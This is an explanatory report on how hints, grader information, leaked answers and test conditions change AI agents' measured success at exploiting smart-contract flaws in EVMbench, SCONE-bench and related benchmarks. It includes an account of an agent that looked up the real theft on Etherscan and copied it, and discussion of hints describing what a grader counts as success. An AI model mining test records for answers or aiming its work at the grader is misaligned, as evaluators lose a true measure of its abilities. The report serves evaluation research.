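# How hints and feedback change the measured exploit success of AI agents

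## How an AI agent's ability to exploit software is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools. Given a program, it can read the source code, run commands, study the output and choose its next step without human input. The abilities that let an agent repair software also let it attack software, so AI companies, government institutes and security researchers test how well agents can exploit flaws. Exploiting a flaw means turning a mistake in a program into a working attack, such as one that moves money out of someone else's account.

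Evaluators usually measure an AI agent's ability to exploit software by its exploit success, the percentage of flaws in a test that the agent turns into a working attack inside a closed test environment. This percentage depends on the model and on the time, tools, attempts, and information that evaluators give it, including information about the flaw or about whether an attack has worked. An agent that knows which function is broken can score very differently from an agent that has only a folder of code, even on the same set of flaws.

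### What goes into a test

A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model its task, then repeatedly carries out the commands the model writes and sends back the output, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. One pass from the first instruction to the end is called a run. Some scaffolds come from model makers, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. OpenCode is an open-source scaffold that works with models from several companies.

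The limit is often a token budget, which is the number of word fragments, or "tokens", that a model may read and write before the scaffold stops the run. Most of the budget goes to reading, because the model rereads the record of its earlier steps each time it acts. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test built on real thefts from blockchain applications, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 read about 2.1 million tokens and wrote 14,000 per exploit task, at a cost of $2.39. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read five times as much, cost $14.92 per task and scored less than half as high. Spending more therefore doesn't guarantee success, but a tight budget can cut off an attack that was going well, so evaluators who want to compare models try to keep such conditions equal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares six models from Anthropic and OpenAI using the same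 scaffold, instructions and computing budget, and caps each model's reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call.

The program under attack runs in a container, an isolated compartment of a computer with its own files. Isolation keeps the agent away from real systems and published answers, and it lets evaluators start every run from the same state. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that evaluators set the difficulty by choosing what else to put in the container. At the hardest setting, the agent gets only the vulnerable code, like an attacker looking for an unreported flaw. Easier settings add a description of the flaw, the patch that later fixed it, or a record of the crash it causes.

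When the run ends, an automatic grader checks the outcome against fixed conditions and gives a score. Some graders only pass or fail a task. Others give partial credit, which can make the percentage slightly misleading, because an agent can score higher while fully solving fewer tasks. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports one case in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro earned 45.8% of the points and fully solved five of the 16 tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on its lowest reasoning setting, earned 37.5% and fully solved six.

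Elicitation is everything evaluators do to bring out a model's abilities, including the instructions, tools, information, budget, attempts and feedback they give it. An unaided score is measured without hints, and an aided score is measured on the same tasks with a stated kind of help. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the higher score it would have reached with better elicitation. Nobody knows the size of this gap until someone tries better elicitation, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

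### Why smart contracts suit such tests

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code. People use a contract by sending it a transaction, a message that names the function to run and includes any payment. Smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). A successful attack often takes the money immediately, and the victims usually cannot reverse the transfer.

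Smart contracts are useful for evaluation because they behave predictably. The Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which executes contracts on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, handles one transaction at a time. Peng and colleagues point out that the same starting state and the same transactions always give the same result. Evaluators can therefore record an agent's transactions, replay them on a fresh copy of the chain and get the same outcome. They can also copy a real blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, which is called forking, and let an agent attack the copy without access to the live chain. A web server is much harder to copy and replay exactly, since its behavior may depend on timing, the network and what other users are doing.

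Success is also easy to verify. An attack worked if the attacker's account holds more at the end and the contract holds less, so no judge has to assess how convincing it looks. Xiao, Killian and colleagues scored agents in dollars on their SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. On the contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 developed exploits worth a combined $4.6 million in simulated funds. However, account balances only reveal flaws that let someone take money, so a flaw that merely freezes a contract does not count.

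### EVMbench

OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench on February 18, 2026. The flaws in its tasks are all of high severity and come from 40 security audits. Most of those audits were open competitions on Code4rena, where independent auditors look for flaws within a fixed period. Several scenarios come from the audit process for Tempo, a blockchain for payments. The designers adapted existing attack demonstrations and wrote the missing ones by hand. According to Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench*, every task has an answer key, which confirms that the task can be solved. Each task runs in its own container with no internet access.

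In detect mode, one of the benchmark's three modes, the agent reads a code repository and writes an audit report. GPT-5, a language model, then judges whether the report identifies each flaw that human auditors found. The score is the share of those flaws that the agent reported. Peng and colleagues tested this judge with doctored reports. GPT-5 accepted all 120 that still identified the right flaw and wrongly accepted 3 of 120 that did not. The scoring rule is weaker than the judge, because it ignores false alarms and any real flaws that the human auditors missed.

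In patch mode the agent edits the code, and it succeeds if the program's original tests still pass while the prepared attack fails.

In exploit mode, the contracts are running on a small private blockchain, and the agent has to drain their funds by sending transactions. The grader replays those transactions in a separate container and checks the balances. Each flaw is worth one point, and an agent that takes only part of the target funds gets that fraction of the point. OpenAI wrote custom graders for this mode, tried to cheat them, and fixed the loopholes it found.

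Peng and colleagues report that each agent got one run per task, without feedback. This means evaluators gave no feedback, but an agent in exploit mode can still look up balances on the private chain as it works. OpenAI thinks agents do best in exploit mode partly because the goal is clear, so they can keep trying until the funds are gone. In detect mode, agents sometimes stopped after the first flaw they found.

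The modes also differ in size. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives this breakdown for the first published version:

| Mode | Flaws | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

The 72.2% is a share of 24 selected flaws, spread over 16 tasks. The Decoder's headline, *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, is true of those 24 but isn't reliable evidence about the other 96. A single flaw moves the score by more than four percentage points.

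OpenAI lists further limits. Widely used contracts receive much more scrutiny than code in an audit competition and may be harder to exploit. The private blockchain starts clean, with stand-ins for some of the contracts that a live chain would hold. It simulates one chain at a time, and attacks that depend on exact timing are out of scope. Peng and colleagues also raise contamination, the presence of test material or its answers in a model's training data. About 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025, so models released in late 2025 and 2026 may have learned from the published reports. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorization.

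It is not yet known how well scores on a clean private chain carry over to a real one. Peng and colleagues took 22 thefts that happened after mid-February 2026 and gave five agents six hours per case on a copy of the real chain from just before the theft. None of the 110 runs made a profit. A few months later, Huang and colleagues also used copies of real chains, and GPT-5.5 earned 43.7% of the available credit. But their agents were told the type of flaw and the broken function in advance, and many of the thefts were old enough to appear in training data. The model, the help and the age of the cases all differed between the two tests, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

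### Two sets of scores

OpenAI has published two versions of its main EVMbench result. In the first, which counts 120 flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% in exploit mode and GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 31.9%, as reported in The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*. The revised announcement counts 117 flaws and gives scores of 71.0% and 33.3%. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in that announcement, but by then the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) had argued that at least four of the benchmark's flaws were invalid.

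The scores are consistent with the loss of one exploit item. For GPT-5.3-Codex, 17.33 points out of 24 is 72.2%, and 16.33 out of 23 is 71.0%. For GPT-5, 7.67 points is 31.9% of 24 and 33.3% of 23. If so, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved the lost item and GPT-5 had not, which would explain why the first score fell and the second rose. The shift is small, but aided and unaided scores are best compared on the same version.

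The difference was much larger when Peng and colleagues repeated the exploit test in late February and early March 2026. Using the same tasks and grader, they ran GPT-5.3-Codex at four levels of reasoning effort. It scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, more than 20 points below OpenAI's figure of 72%. The best agent in the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 61.1%. Most configurations had only one trial, and the models came through an intermediary, OpenRouter, instead of directly from their makers, so chance or differences in service may account for some of the shortfall. Even so, the 72% looks more like the result of one test set-up, meaning all the conditions under which the agent worked, than a fixed property of GPT-5.3-Codex.

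All of these scores are for models released by February 2026, but newer models have been scored in detect mode. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, found that GPT-5.5 detected 65.8% of the 120 flaws and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 51.7%, both above the 47.5% that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached when Peng and colleagues ran the detect tasks. They then gave the agents a library of 83 "skills", which are folders of written instructions and checklists that an agent can open when it judges them useful. GPT-5.5 opened some in every audit, and its score rose to 80.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened any and detected two more flaws than before, probably by chance. Whether an agent uses the skills seems to depend mostly on the model, since the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro ignored the library altogether under the same Codex scaffold as GPT-5.5.

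AI agents have also become better at exploiting software quickly, so EVMbench's published exploit scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. According to Paradigm, the top models could exploit fewer than 20% of the fund-draining flaws when work on EVMbench began. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a "step-change" over earlier models. In early December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks.

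Exploit scores are more useful for comparing the same model under different conditions. GPT-5.2's exploit score in the first version of EVMbench was 62.5% without help, and Peng and colleagues note that it rose to 95.8% with hints about both the flaw and the grading.

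## The EVMbench hint experiment

EVMbench tested how much hints affected GPT-5.2's exploit score. The model attempted the exploit tasks without hints, with mechanism-level hints, and with both mechanism-level and grading-level hints. Mechanism-level hints describe which part of the program's logic is broken, and grading-level hints describe what the grader checks or counts as success. The percentages below are from Peng and colleagues, and the last column converts them into points, assuming 24 exploit flaws worth one point each.

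| Help given to GPT-5.2 | Exploit score | Points out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 15 |
| Mechanism-level hints | 76.4% | 18.33 |
| Mechanism-level and grading-level hints | 95.8% | 23 |

### What the agent learns from a hint

Suppose a contract holds its members' savings and pays them back on request. With a location hint, the agent learns that the flaw is in the withdrawal function but still has to work out what is wrong. With a mechanism-level hint, it learns that the contract checks each request against an out-of-date balance. This usually reveals the location too, because the agent can search for the code that handles balances. To exploit the flaw, it still has to decide which transactions to send, in what order and for what amounts.

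A grading-level hint describes the test rather than the contract. In the same example, the agent might learn that the grader counts only money that reaches one specific account.

Evaluators often combine several kinds of help. CyberChainBench, for instance, gave its agents both the broken function and the type of flaw. Yan also counts a proof of concept, a short demonstration that triggers the flaw, as a possible hint. This is closer to a leaked answer, since the agent starts from something that already works. With a fully leaked answer, such as the answer key to an EVMbench task, the agent would only have to copy the attack.

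GPT-5.2 may have had some leaked information even without hints, since its training data extends to August 2025, according to OpenZeppelin, and may include many of the audit reports. EVMbench's scripts and hints contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that AI developers can search for to keep test material out of training data. The string may protect future tests, but it does nothing about audit reports that models have already been trained on.

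Contamination could distort the measured effect of the mechanism-level hints in either direction. Audit reports explain what is wrong with the code, so a model that had memorized one would gain less from a hint about the mechanism. But a hint might also trigger recall of a report that the model would not otherwise have used, which would make the hint look more useful than it is. The grading-level hints are less susceptible to this problem because OpenAI wrote the exploit graders for EVMbench, so older audit reports could not have described them.

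According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, the graders run checks on contracts and balances that are specific to each flaw. The information about grading that would help an agent may therefore differ from task to task. The test chain also filters out commands meant only for simulations, so the agent cannot edit the chain's records to give itself money. Even with both kinds of hint, GPT-5.2 had to send transactions that worked.

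Peng and colleagues, Cantina and The Decoder all report results from the experiment, but none describes what the hints contained. Cantina calls the mechanism-level hint "medium-level", which suggests there were weaker and stronger ones. The grading-level hints could have been anything from a general statement of the goal to the exact condition the grader checked, so it is unclear how close they came to giving away the answer.

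### How much each hint added

The mechanism-level hints raised GPT-5.2's exploit score by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the grading-level hints raised it by another 19.4. About 58% of the total gain came after hints had identified the broken mechanism.

The difference is larger as a share of the points still available. Without hints, GPT-5.2 missed nine of the 24 points. The mechanism-level hints recovered 3.33 of those nine, or 37%. The grading-level hints then recovered 4.67 of the remaining 5.67, or 82%. Only one point was left, so the test could measure little benefit from any further help.

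These effects are large compared with the difference between models. Without hints, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 9.7 points higher than the older GPT-5.2 in the first version of EVMbench. With mechanism-level hints, GPT-5.2 scored about four points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex did without hints. GPT-5.3-Codex could not have matched the full gain of 33.3 points, because it started at 72.2% and had only 27.8 points left to gain. The same hints can therefore look less useful as models get better.

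GPT-5.2 may have gained many of the 4.67 points by finishing attacks that had already earned partial credit. It may instead have exploited four or five flaws that it had previously failed to exploit at all. The averages fit both explanations. Scores for each flaw under each condition would show whether the grading-level hints led to new attacks or mostly helped the agent complete existing ones.

The mechanism-level hints had a much larger effect in patch mode, where the agent repairs the code. Unaided, the agent fixed about 39% of the flaws, according to The Decoder. With a mechanism-level hint, it fixed 90.2% according to Peng and colleagues and 93.9% according to Cantina, a gain of 51 to 55 points, compared with 13.9 in exploit mode. The designers concluded that patching is difficult mainly because flaws are hard to find in large codebases. The gains in the two modes can't be compared directly,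 however, because the modes use different sets of flaws and start from different unaided scores.

The gain of 33.3 points is meaningful only alongside the designers' own unaided score of 62.5%. Peng and colleagues did not repeat the hint experiment, but they ran GPT-5.2 on the exploit tasks without hints, and it scored between 16.7% and 37.5%, depending on the reasoning setting. Subtracting one of these scores from the designers' 95.8% with hints would give a gain of at least 58 points, but that figure would mix the effect of the hints with every other difference between the two test set-ups.

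### Conflicting accounts

Published accounts disagree about the model, the hints and some of the scores:

| Account | Model | Exploit, unaided | Exploit, with hints | Patch, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 76.4% (mechanism), 95.8% (both) | 90.2% |
| Cantina | GPT-5.3 | Not given | 73.8% (mechanism) | 93.9% |
| The Decoder | Not named | 63% | 96% ("location") | 94% |

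The hint experiment almost certainly used GPT-5.2. Cantina writes that the mechanism hint made GPT-5.3's performance "skyrocket", but GPT-5.3-Codex already scored 72.2% in exploit mode without hints, so a rise to 73.8% would have been only 1.6 points. The Decoder reports unaided scores of 63% for exploits and 39% for patches. These differ from GPT-5.3-Codex's 72.2% and 41.5%, while the exploit score matches GPT-5.2's 62.5% after rounding.

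The Decoder also attributes the whole rise from 63% to 96% to hints about a flaw's location, although the agent reached 96% only after it had grading-level hints as well. A reader would conclude that showing an agent the right code was enough to make nearly every attack succeed. In Peng and colleagues' breakdown, knowing the broken mechanism, which is more than knowing the location, raised the score only to 76.4%.

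Peng and colleagues discuss the two steps separately, but in their conclusion they credit "human-provided context" with the full rise to 95.8%. They use the result to argue that human auditors should guide AI agents by sharing what they know about an application. The 13.9-point gain supports that argument better than the full 33.3 points, because an auditor can explain how a contract is meant to work but has no benchmark grader to describe.

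Other accounts give a rise from 65.2% to 95.7%. The difference is probably because one flaw was apparently removed from the exploit set, which would also explain OpenAI's two sets of scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. With 24 flaws, 15 points is 62.5% and 23 points is 95.8%. With 23 flaws, 15 points is 65.2% and 22 points is 95.7%. If this inference from the percentages is right, GPT-5.2 earned no credit on the removed flaw without hints and full credit with both kinds of hint.

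The removal of one flaw cannot explain why Cantina gives 73.8% for the mechanism-level hint instead of 76.4%. A score of 76.4% on 24 flaws is 18.33 points. Without the removed flaw, GPT-5.2 would have scored 75.4% (17.33 points out of 23) if it had earned full credit on that flaw, or 79.7% if it had earned none. Both scores are above 73.8%, and Cantina also lists 24 exploit flaws, not 23. The designers may have rerun or rescored this condition between versions of their paper, or one of the accounts may contain a mistake.

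The disagreement amounts to only about six-tenths of one flaw, and the grading-level hints added more than the mechanism-level hints either way. With 73.8% as the middle score, the mechanism-level hints added 11.3 points and the grading-level hints added another 22. On the 23-flaw version, the grading-level hints still added more for every middle score that removing one flaw could produce, though at one extreme the gains are nearly equal, at 14.5 points for the mechanism-level hints and 15.9 for the grading-level hints.

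The patch scores have a similar problem. Cantina lists 45 patch flaws, but neither 90.2% nor GPT-5.3-Codex's unaided 41.5% corresponds to a whole number of flaws out of 45. Both would fit a set of 41 flaws, with 37 and 17 successfully patched. The designers may have left some flaws out of the score or averaged several runs. Until the count is clear, "90% to 94%" is a safer summary of the aided patch result than either exact figure.

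### The missing condition

EVMbench added grading-level hints on top of mechanism-level hints, so the 19.4-point gain applies to an agent that already has hints identifying the broken mechanism. There is no published score for GPT-5.2 with grading-level hints alone, so the separate effect of those hints is unknown.

It is also unknown whether the two kinds of hint interact, meaning that the value of one depends on whether the agent has the other. Let *G* be the missing score for grading-level hints alone. The interaction is the gain from grading-level hints when the agent knows the mechanism, minus the gain when it does not:

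(95.8 − 76.4) − (*G* − 62.5) = 81.9 − *G*

A positive result would mean that the hints work better together than their separate effects would predict, and a negative result would mean that they partly substitute for each other. Three possible values of *G* show how much depends on the missing score:

| Hypothetical score with grading-level hints alone | Gain from grading-level hints alone | Further gain from mechanism-level hints | Interaction |
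|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0 points | 33.3 points | +19.4 points |
| 81.9% | 19.4 points | 13.9 points | 0 points |
| 95.8% | 33.3 points | 0 points | −13.9 points |

The published scores are compatible with any value of *G* from 62.5% to 95.8%. At 62.5%, knowing how the grader works would not help an agent that had not been told about the flaw. At 95.8%, the agent would not need the mechanism-level hints, because it could find and exploit the flaws once it understood what counted as success. It would be wrong to attribute 58% of the improvement to grading information, because the split could be quite different if the designers had added the hints in the opposite order.

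The amount of information is another possible explanation for the gain. Agents with both kinds of hint had more help overall than agents with only one, and EVMbench reports no comparison in which agents received the same amount of extra detail about the flaw instead of about the grading. A more detailed mechanism-level hint might have produced some of the same gain.

The experiment also covers only one model, GPT-5.2, and models can respond very differently to the same help, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did when Gao and colleagues gave them a library of skills. Evaluators could determine whether there is an interaction for GPT-5.2 by running it on the same 16 exploit tasks with only grading-level hints. They would need to run all four conditions for any other model.

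## Finding a flaw and exploiting it: what a mechanism-level hint removes

To exploit a flaw, an agent has to find it and then build a working attack. EVMbench concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck", a claim that Peng and colleagues quote and dispute. The argument was that a hint about the broken mechanism removes the need to find the flaw, so if the score then jumps, finding it must have been the main obstacle. The Decoder repeated the conclusion without separating exploits from patches.

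### Testing the argument

The argument treats success as the product of two chances:

success without hints ≈ chance of finding the flaw × chance of exploiting it once found

A good mechanism-level hint brings the chance of finding the flaw close to 100%, so any points the agent still misses must have some other cause.

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured both chances on 72 publicly known flaws in software for building AI agents. The system found 71.8% of the flaws by analyzing the code, and it exploited 88.0% when given a description of the flaw. Multiplying the two gives 63.2%, close to the 59.3% it achieved when it had to do both, so the formula is a reasonable approximation for this test.

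The table below shows how many of the missing points agents recovered once they knew about the flaw.

| Test | Score without hints | Score with the flaw described | Missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, patch | About 39% | 90.2% to 93.9% | 84% to 90% |
| AgentXploit-Bench, exploit | 59.3% | 88.0% | 71% |
| EVMbench, exploit | 62.5% | 76.4% | 37% |

The designers' claim fits EVMbench's patch mode well. Even Peng and colleagues accept it for that mode, and they left patching out of their own tests because they considered it largely another test of detection.

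Patching can remain difficult even after an agent knows the flaw. In CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues gave agents the type of flaw, the broken function and the transactions from the original attack. The grader replayed the attack to check that the patch blocked it, then replayed past legitimate transactions to check that they still worked. GPT-5.5 repaired only 23.4% of the 94 contracts in the patch test. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its patches also preserved normal use. Stopping an attack is easy if the patch can disable the whole function, so the difficulty of patching depends partly on how thoroughly the grader checks that the contract still works.

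For exploitation, the AgentXploit results support the designers' claim. Liang and colleagues examined 29 failures from one run and found that the system missed the flaw in 20 of them. But their descriptions also stated the goal of the attack, so some of the 71% recovery may come from knowing the goal.

EVMbench's own exploit results support the claim less well, because GPT-5.2 recovered more than half of the missing points only when it also had grading-level hints.

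Discovery may have been a smaller obstacle in exploit mode than in detect mode. No agent tested found more than 45.6% of the 120 flaws in detect mode, but GPT-5.2 earned 62.5% of the exploit points without hints, so it found many of those flaws by itself. The 24 flaws the designers selected for exploit mode may have been easier to find than the rest, or the clear goal may have kept the agent searching for longer. Detect scores may also be slightly too low, because an agent loses credit for leaving out flaws that OpenZeppelin considers invalid.

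### The 22 recent thefts

Peng and colleagues tested models on 22 recent thefts. The models were already public by February 19, 2026, so the thefts came too late to be in their training data. Each case involved a confirmed financial loss and a single serious logic flaw, and the researchers required an attack they could reproduce in isolation.

They first asked eight agents to find the flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 20 for which it had a valid grade, or 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the weakest, with six of 20. All or nearly all of the agents found six of the flaws, and none found four of the others.

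Five agents then attempted the exploits without hints. An exploit counted only if it left the attacker with a net profit, and none of the 110 attempts made one. The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the chain without settling on an attack. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions, and others couldn't combine the steps needed for a profitable attack.

Four of the five agents had also taken the detection test in the same configuration, and together they had correctly identified a flaw 46 times. If they could exploit even one in ten of the flaws they found, they should have produced four or five working attacks. They produced none, which is strong evidence that finding a flaw was not enough to exploit it in this test set-up.

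Peng and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about why the agents failed. They tested detection and exploitation in separate runs, so an agent that found a flaw in the detection run may have missed it in the exploit run. They also did not run the exploit tasks with the flaw described, which would have tested the designers' argument directly. They acknowledge that their stricter conditions explain part of the difference from EVMbench.

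### Guidance and a leaked answer

In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* (2026), Park and Gleason tested agents on 20 past thefts on Ethereum that involved price manipulation. They work at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. DeFi, short for decentralized finance, refers to financial services that run on smart contracts. A lending contract, for example, might value collateral using the current price in a trading pool, which an attacker can briefly distort with a large trade. Recognizing this weakness is often much easier than making money from it.

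The agent was GPT-5.4 running in Codex. Park and Gleason gave it the address of the target contract, a copy of the blockchain and standard development tools. They also told it to look for a price-manipulation flaw, so even the starting condition included a hint. An exploit counted if it made more than $100.

| Condition | Successful exploits |
|---|---|
| Later transactions visible | 10 of 20 |
| Later transactions hidden | 2 of 20 |
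| Later transactions hidden, with guidance based on the answers | 14 of 20 |

The initial score of 50% was misleading because the agent could look up the real theft. Park and Gleason had let the agent use Etherscan, a service for looking up contracts and transactions on Ethereum, to read source code. The agent also used it to find transactions from after the starting point, including the theft, and modeled its own attack on what it found. When Park and Gleason limited the service to information about the code, the score fell to 10%.

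Such leaks are a particular risk in tests based on past thefts, because a public blockchain permanently records the successful attack. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of this information by deliberately giving agents public answers. They rebuilt past cases on a local chain and then changed the conditions for reaching the flaw, for example by requiring users to register first. The flaw was still exploitable, but the original attack no longer worked without changes.

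Across two models, a public answer raised exploit success by 33.6 percentage points on the original version, to 85.2%. After two changes to that version, the answer added only 9.8 points, to reach 72.1%. In patch tasks, it added 21.3 points both before and after the changes. An explanation of how to repair a flaw often remains useful after changes that require the attack to be rewritten.

Park and Gleason next gave their agent written guidance based on all 20 thefts. It included categories of flaws, a working procedure and templates for several kinds of attack. Although they worded the guidance in general terms, it covered every type of flaw in the test. With this tailored help, the agent's success rose from two cases to 14, but the result does not show that the same guidance would work on other contracts.

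According to Park and Gleason, the agent identified the core flaw in every case where it failed. They do not give separate counts for runs with and without guidance, and the finding is less surprising for the guided runs. In some failures, the agent missed a way to combine several contracts. In others, it had the right strategy but rejected it because it underestimated the profit. This problem also depended on the profit threshold.

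Park and Gleason conclude that the agent was limited by the complexity of these attacks, not by a lack of knowledge. The six failures that remained after guidance support this conclusion, but the 12 additional successes are evidence against it. If the agent could already identify the flaws, the guidance must have helped mainly by explaining how to turn them into attacks. Knowing how to do that is also knowledge, but a mechanism-level hint would not normally include it.

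### Why SCONE-bench gave a different result

Xiao, Killian and colleagues found much higher exploit success on real contracts in December 2025, before Peng and colleagues ran their tests. For 207 of the 405 contracts in SCONE-bench (51.1%), at least one of the ten models they tested produced a working exploit. This score combines all ten models, with eight runs each, so it is a poor measure of how often one agent succeeds on one attempt.

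The results for recent thefts are a better comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that attackers had robbed after June 1, 2025, which Xiao and colleagues used as its training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, succeeded in none of the 22 cases that Peng and colleagues used.

| Condition | The 22 thefts | SCONE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per case | One per agent | Eight per model |
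| Time limit | Six hours | 60 minutes |
| Starting funds | Agent had to arrange the tokens for its attack | 1,000,000 units of the chain's own currency |
| Information about the chain | Agent had to look it up | Balances, contract settings and exchange data supplied |
| Profit required | Any net profit | At least 0.1 units of the chain's currency |

The remaining possible explanations for the zero are the number of attempts, the starting funds, the supplied information and the choice of cases. A weaker model or a shorter time limit can't explain it, since Opus 4.6 was newer and had six times as long. A stricter profit requirement can't either, since SCONE-bench required a larger minimum profit.

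Starting funds could matter because many attacks briefly need a large amount of money. Attackers often get it through a flash loan, which they take out and repay within one transaction. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, gave their agents large reserves so that they could skip this step. Across six models that are now more than a year old, their system exploited 26 of 36 contracts from real thefts at least once. The agents also had the advantage of up to five tries per run, with feedback after each failure.

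SCONE-bench could still overstate what an agent can do with an unfamiliar contract, because every contract in it was known to be vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws and produced exploits worth $3,694 in simulated funds. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. Nobody knows how many of the other contracts were exploitable, so the test doesn't give a success rate. But it shows that agents could already find and exploit some real flaws from start to finish in 2025.

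### Results from later models

The zero result on the 22 thefts comes from five agents that used models released by February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the strongest models of late 2026, but results on other tests have risen well above zero.

In Huang and colleagues' tests from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 38.8% of the available exploit credit on thefts from 2025 or later, compared with 44.9% on older ones. The small drop suggests that memorized cases were not the main reason for its success. The agent was told the type of flaw and the broken function, which removed most of the discovery work, but it still earned less than half of the credit in both groups.

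Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed every other model the company evaluated on an updated version of SCONE-bench. Mythos Preview also led on *ExploitGym*, which tests whether agents can turn vulnerabilities in conventional software into working attacks. According to *ExploitGym* (2026), it solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit, and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Those scores are for programs with standard defenses switched off, and success fell substantially with them on.

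The newest detailed results on smart contracts come from Peng, Huang and colleagues, who tested six models in the fall of 2026 on rebuilt versions of past thefts and audit findings. Exploit success ranged from 27.9% for Gemma-4-31B-IT to 65.2% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These agents had internet access and sometimes copied public answers, so the scores reflect some outside help. The six models did not include the most capable ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

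All six models scored higher on exploitation than on detection, where scores ranged from 26.6% to 46.6%. This is possible even if an agent must find a flaw before exploiting it, because the two tasks have different standards. A detection report had to give the correct location, cause and impact, while an exploit only had to achieve the goal, and the agent could test its ideas along the way. Comparing the two scores is therefore a poor way to tell whether finding or exploiting flaws limits agents more, whichever score is higher. Giving agents a description of the flaw and measuring how their exploit scores change is more informative.

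### Where each claim fits

The discovery claim fits flaws that lead almost directly to an attack. If a contract forgets to check who is calling a sensitive function, an agent that notices the mistake already has much of what it needs for an attack. Gervais and Zhou's system performed well on access-control flaws like this and on general logic errors. It was much weaker on flaws in how tokens and trading pools track their balances, where an attack often depends on moving precise amounts.

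The opposing claim, that building the attack is the main obstacle, fits cases where profit depends on several contracts or on careful calculation. Peng, Huang and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash correctly identified the flaw but could not authorize a deposit that its attack needed, so all 45,000 reward tokens stayed in the contract. Qwen3.8-Max solved the same problem and took all but eight of the tokens.

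Complicated contracts can also make the flaw itself harder to find. In the 22 thefts that Peng and colleagues studied, agents easily found flaws confined to a single function, but the flaws that most or all agents missed typically involved interactions between contracts. An agent may fail on such a case because it misses the flaw, can't build the attack, or both.

The number of steps in an attack is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort their cases into three levels. Easy cases need a single step, medium ones need several steps and often a flash loan, and hard ones involve an attack that runs through several applications. Given the type of flaw and the broken function, GPT-5.5 earned 39.8% of the exploit credit on easy cases, 50.5% on medium ones and 33.2% on hard ones. By mid-2026, multi-step attacks did not necessarily stop the best agents, but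 they still failed more often when they had to coordinate an attack across several applications.

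## Benchmarks that give agents information in steps

EVMbench tested its hints on one model and about two dozen flaws. Several benchmarks for conventional software build the same comparison into the test. Evaluators keep the task, model, budget and grader fixed and give the agent more information in stages, called levels. Each level usually adds to the information in the level below it.

The difference in an agent's score between two neighboring levels measures how much the new information helped that agent, given its budget and what it already knew. A large gain means that the agent could use the information but had not found it in time on its own. A gain near zero may mean that the agent had already worked out the information or that it could not use it. To tell which, evaluators also need records of the runs or a separate score for an earlier stage of the task.

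### Early comparisons

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a secret piece of text, the flag. The researchers divided each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and made the flag itself the last question. In guided mode, an agent worked through the questions in order, which showed it what to look for at each step. An agent in unguided mode got only the task as a whole.

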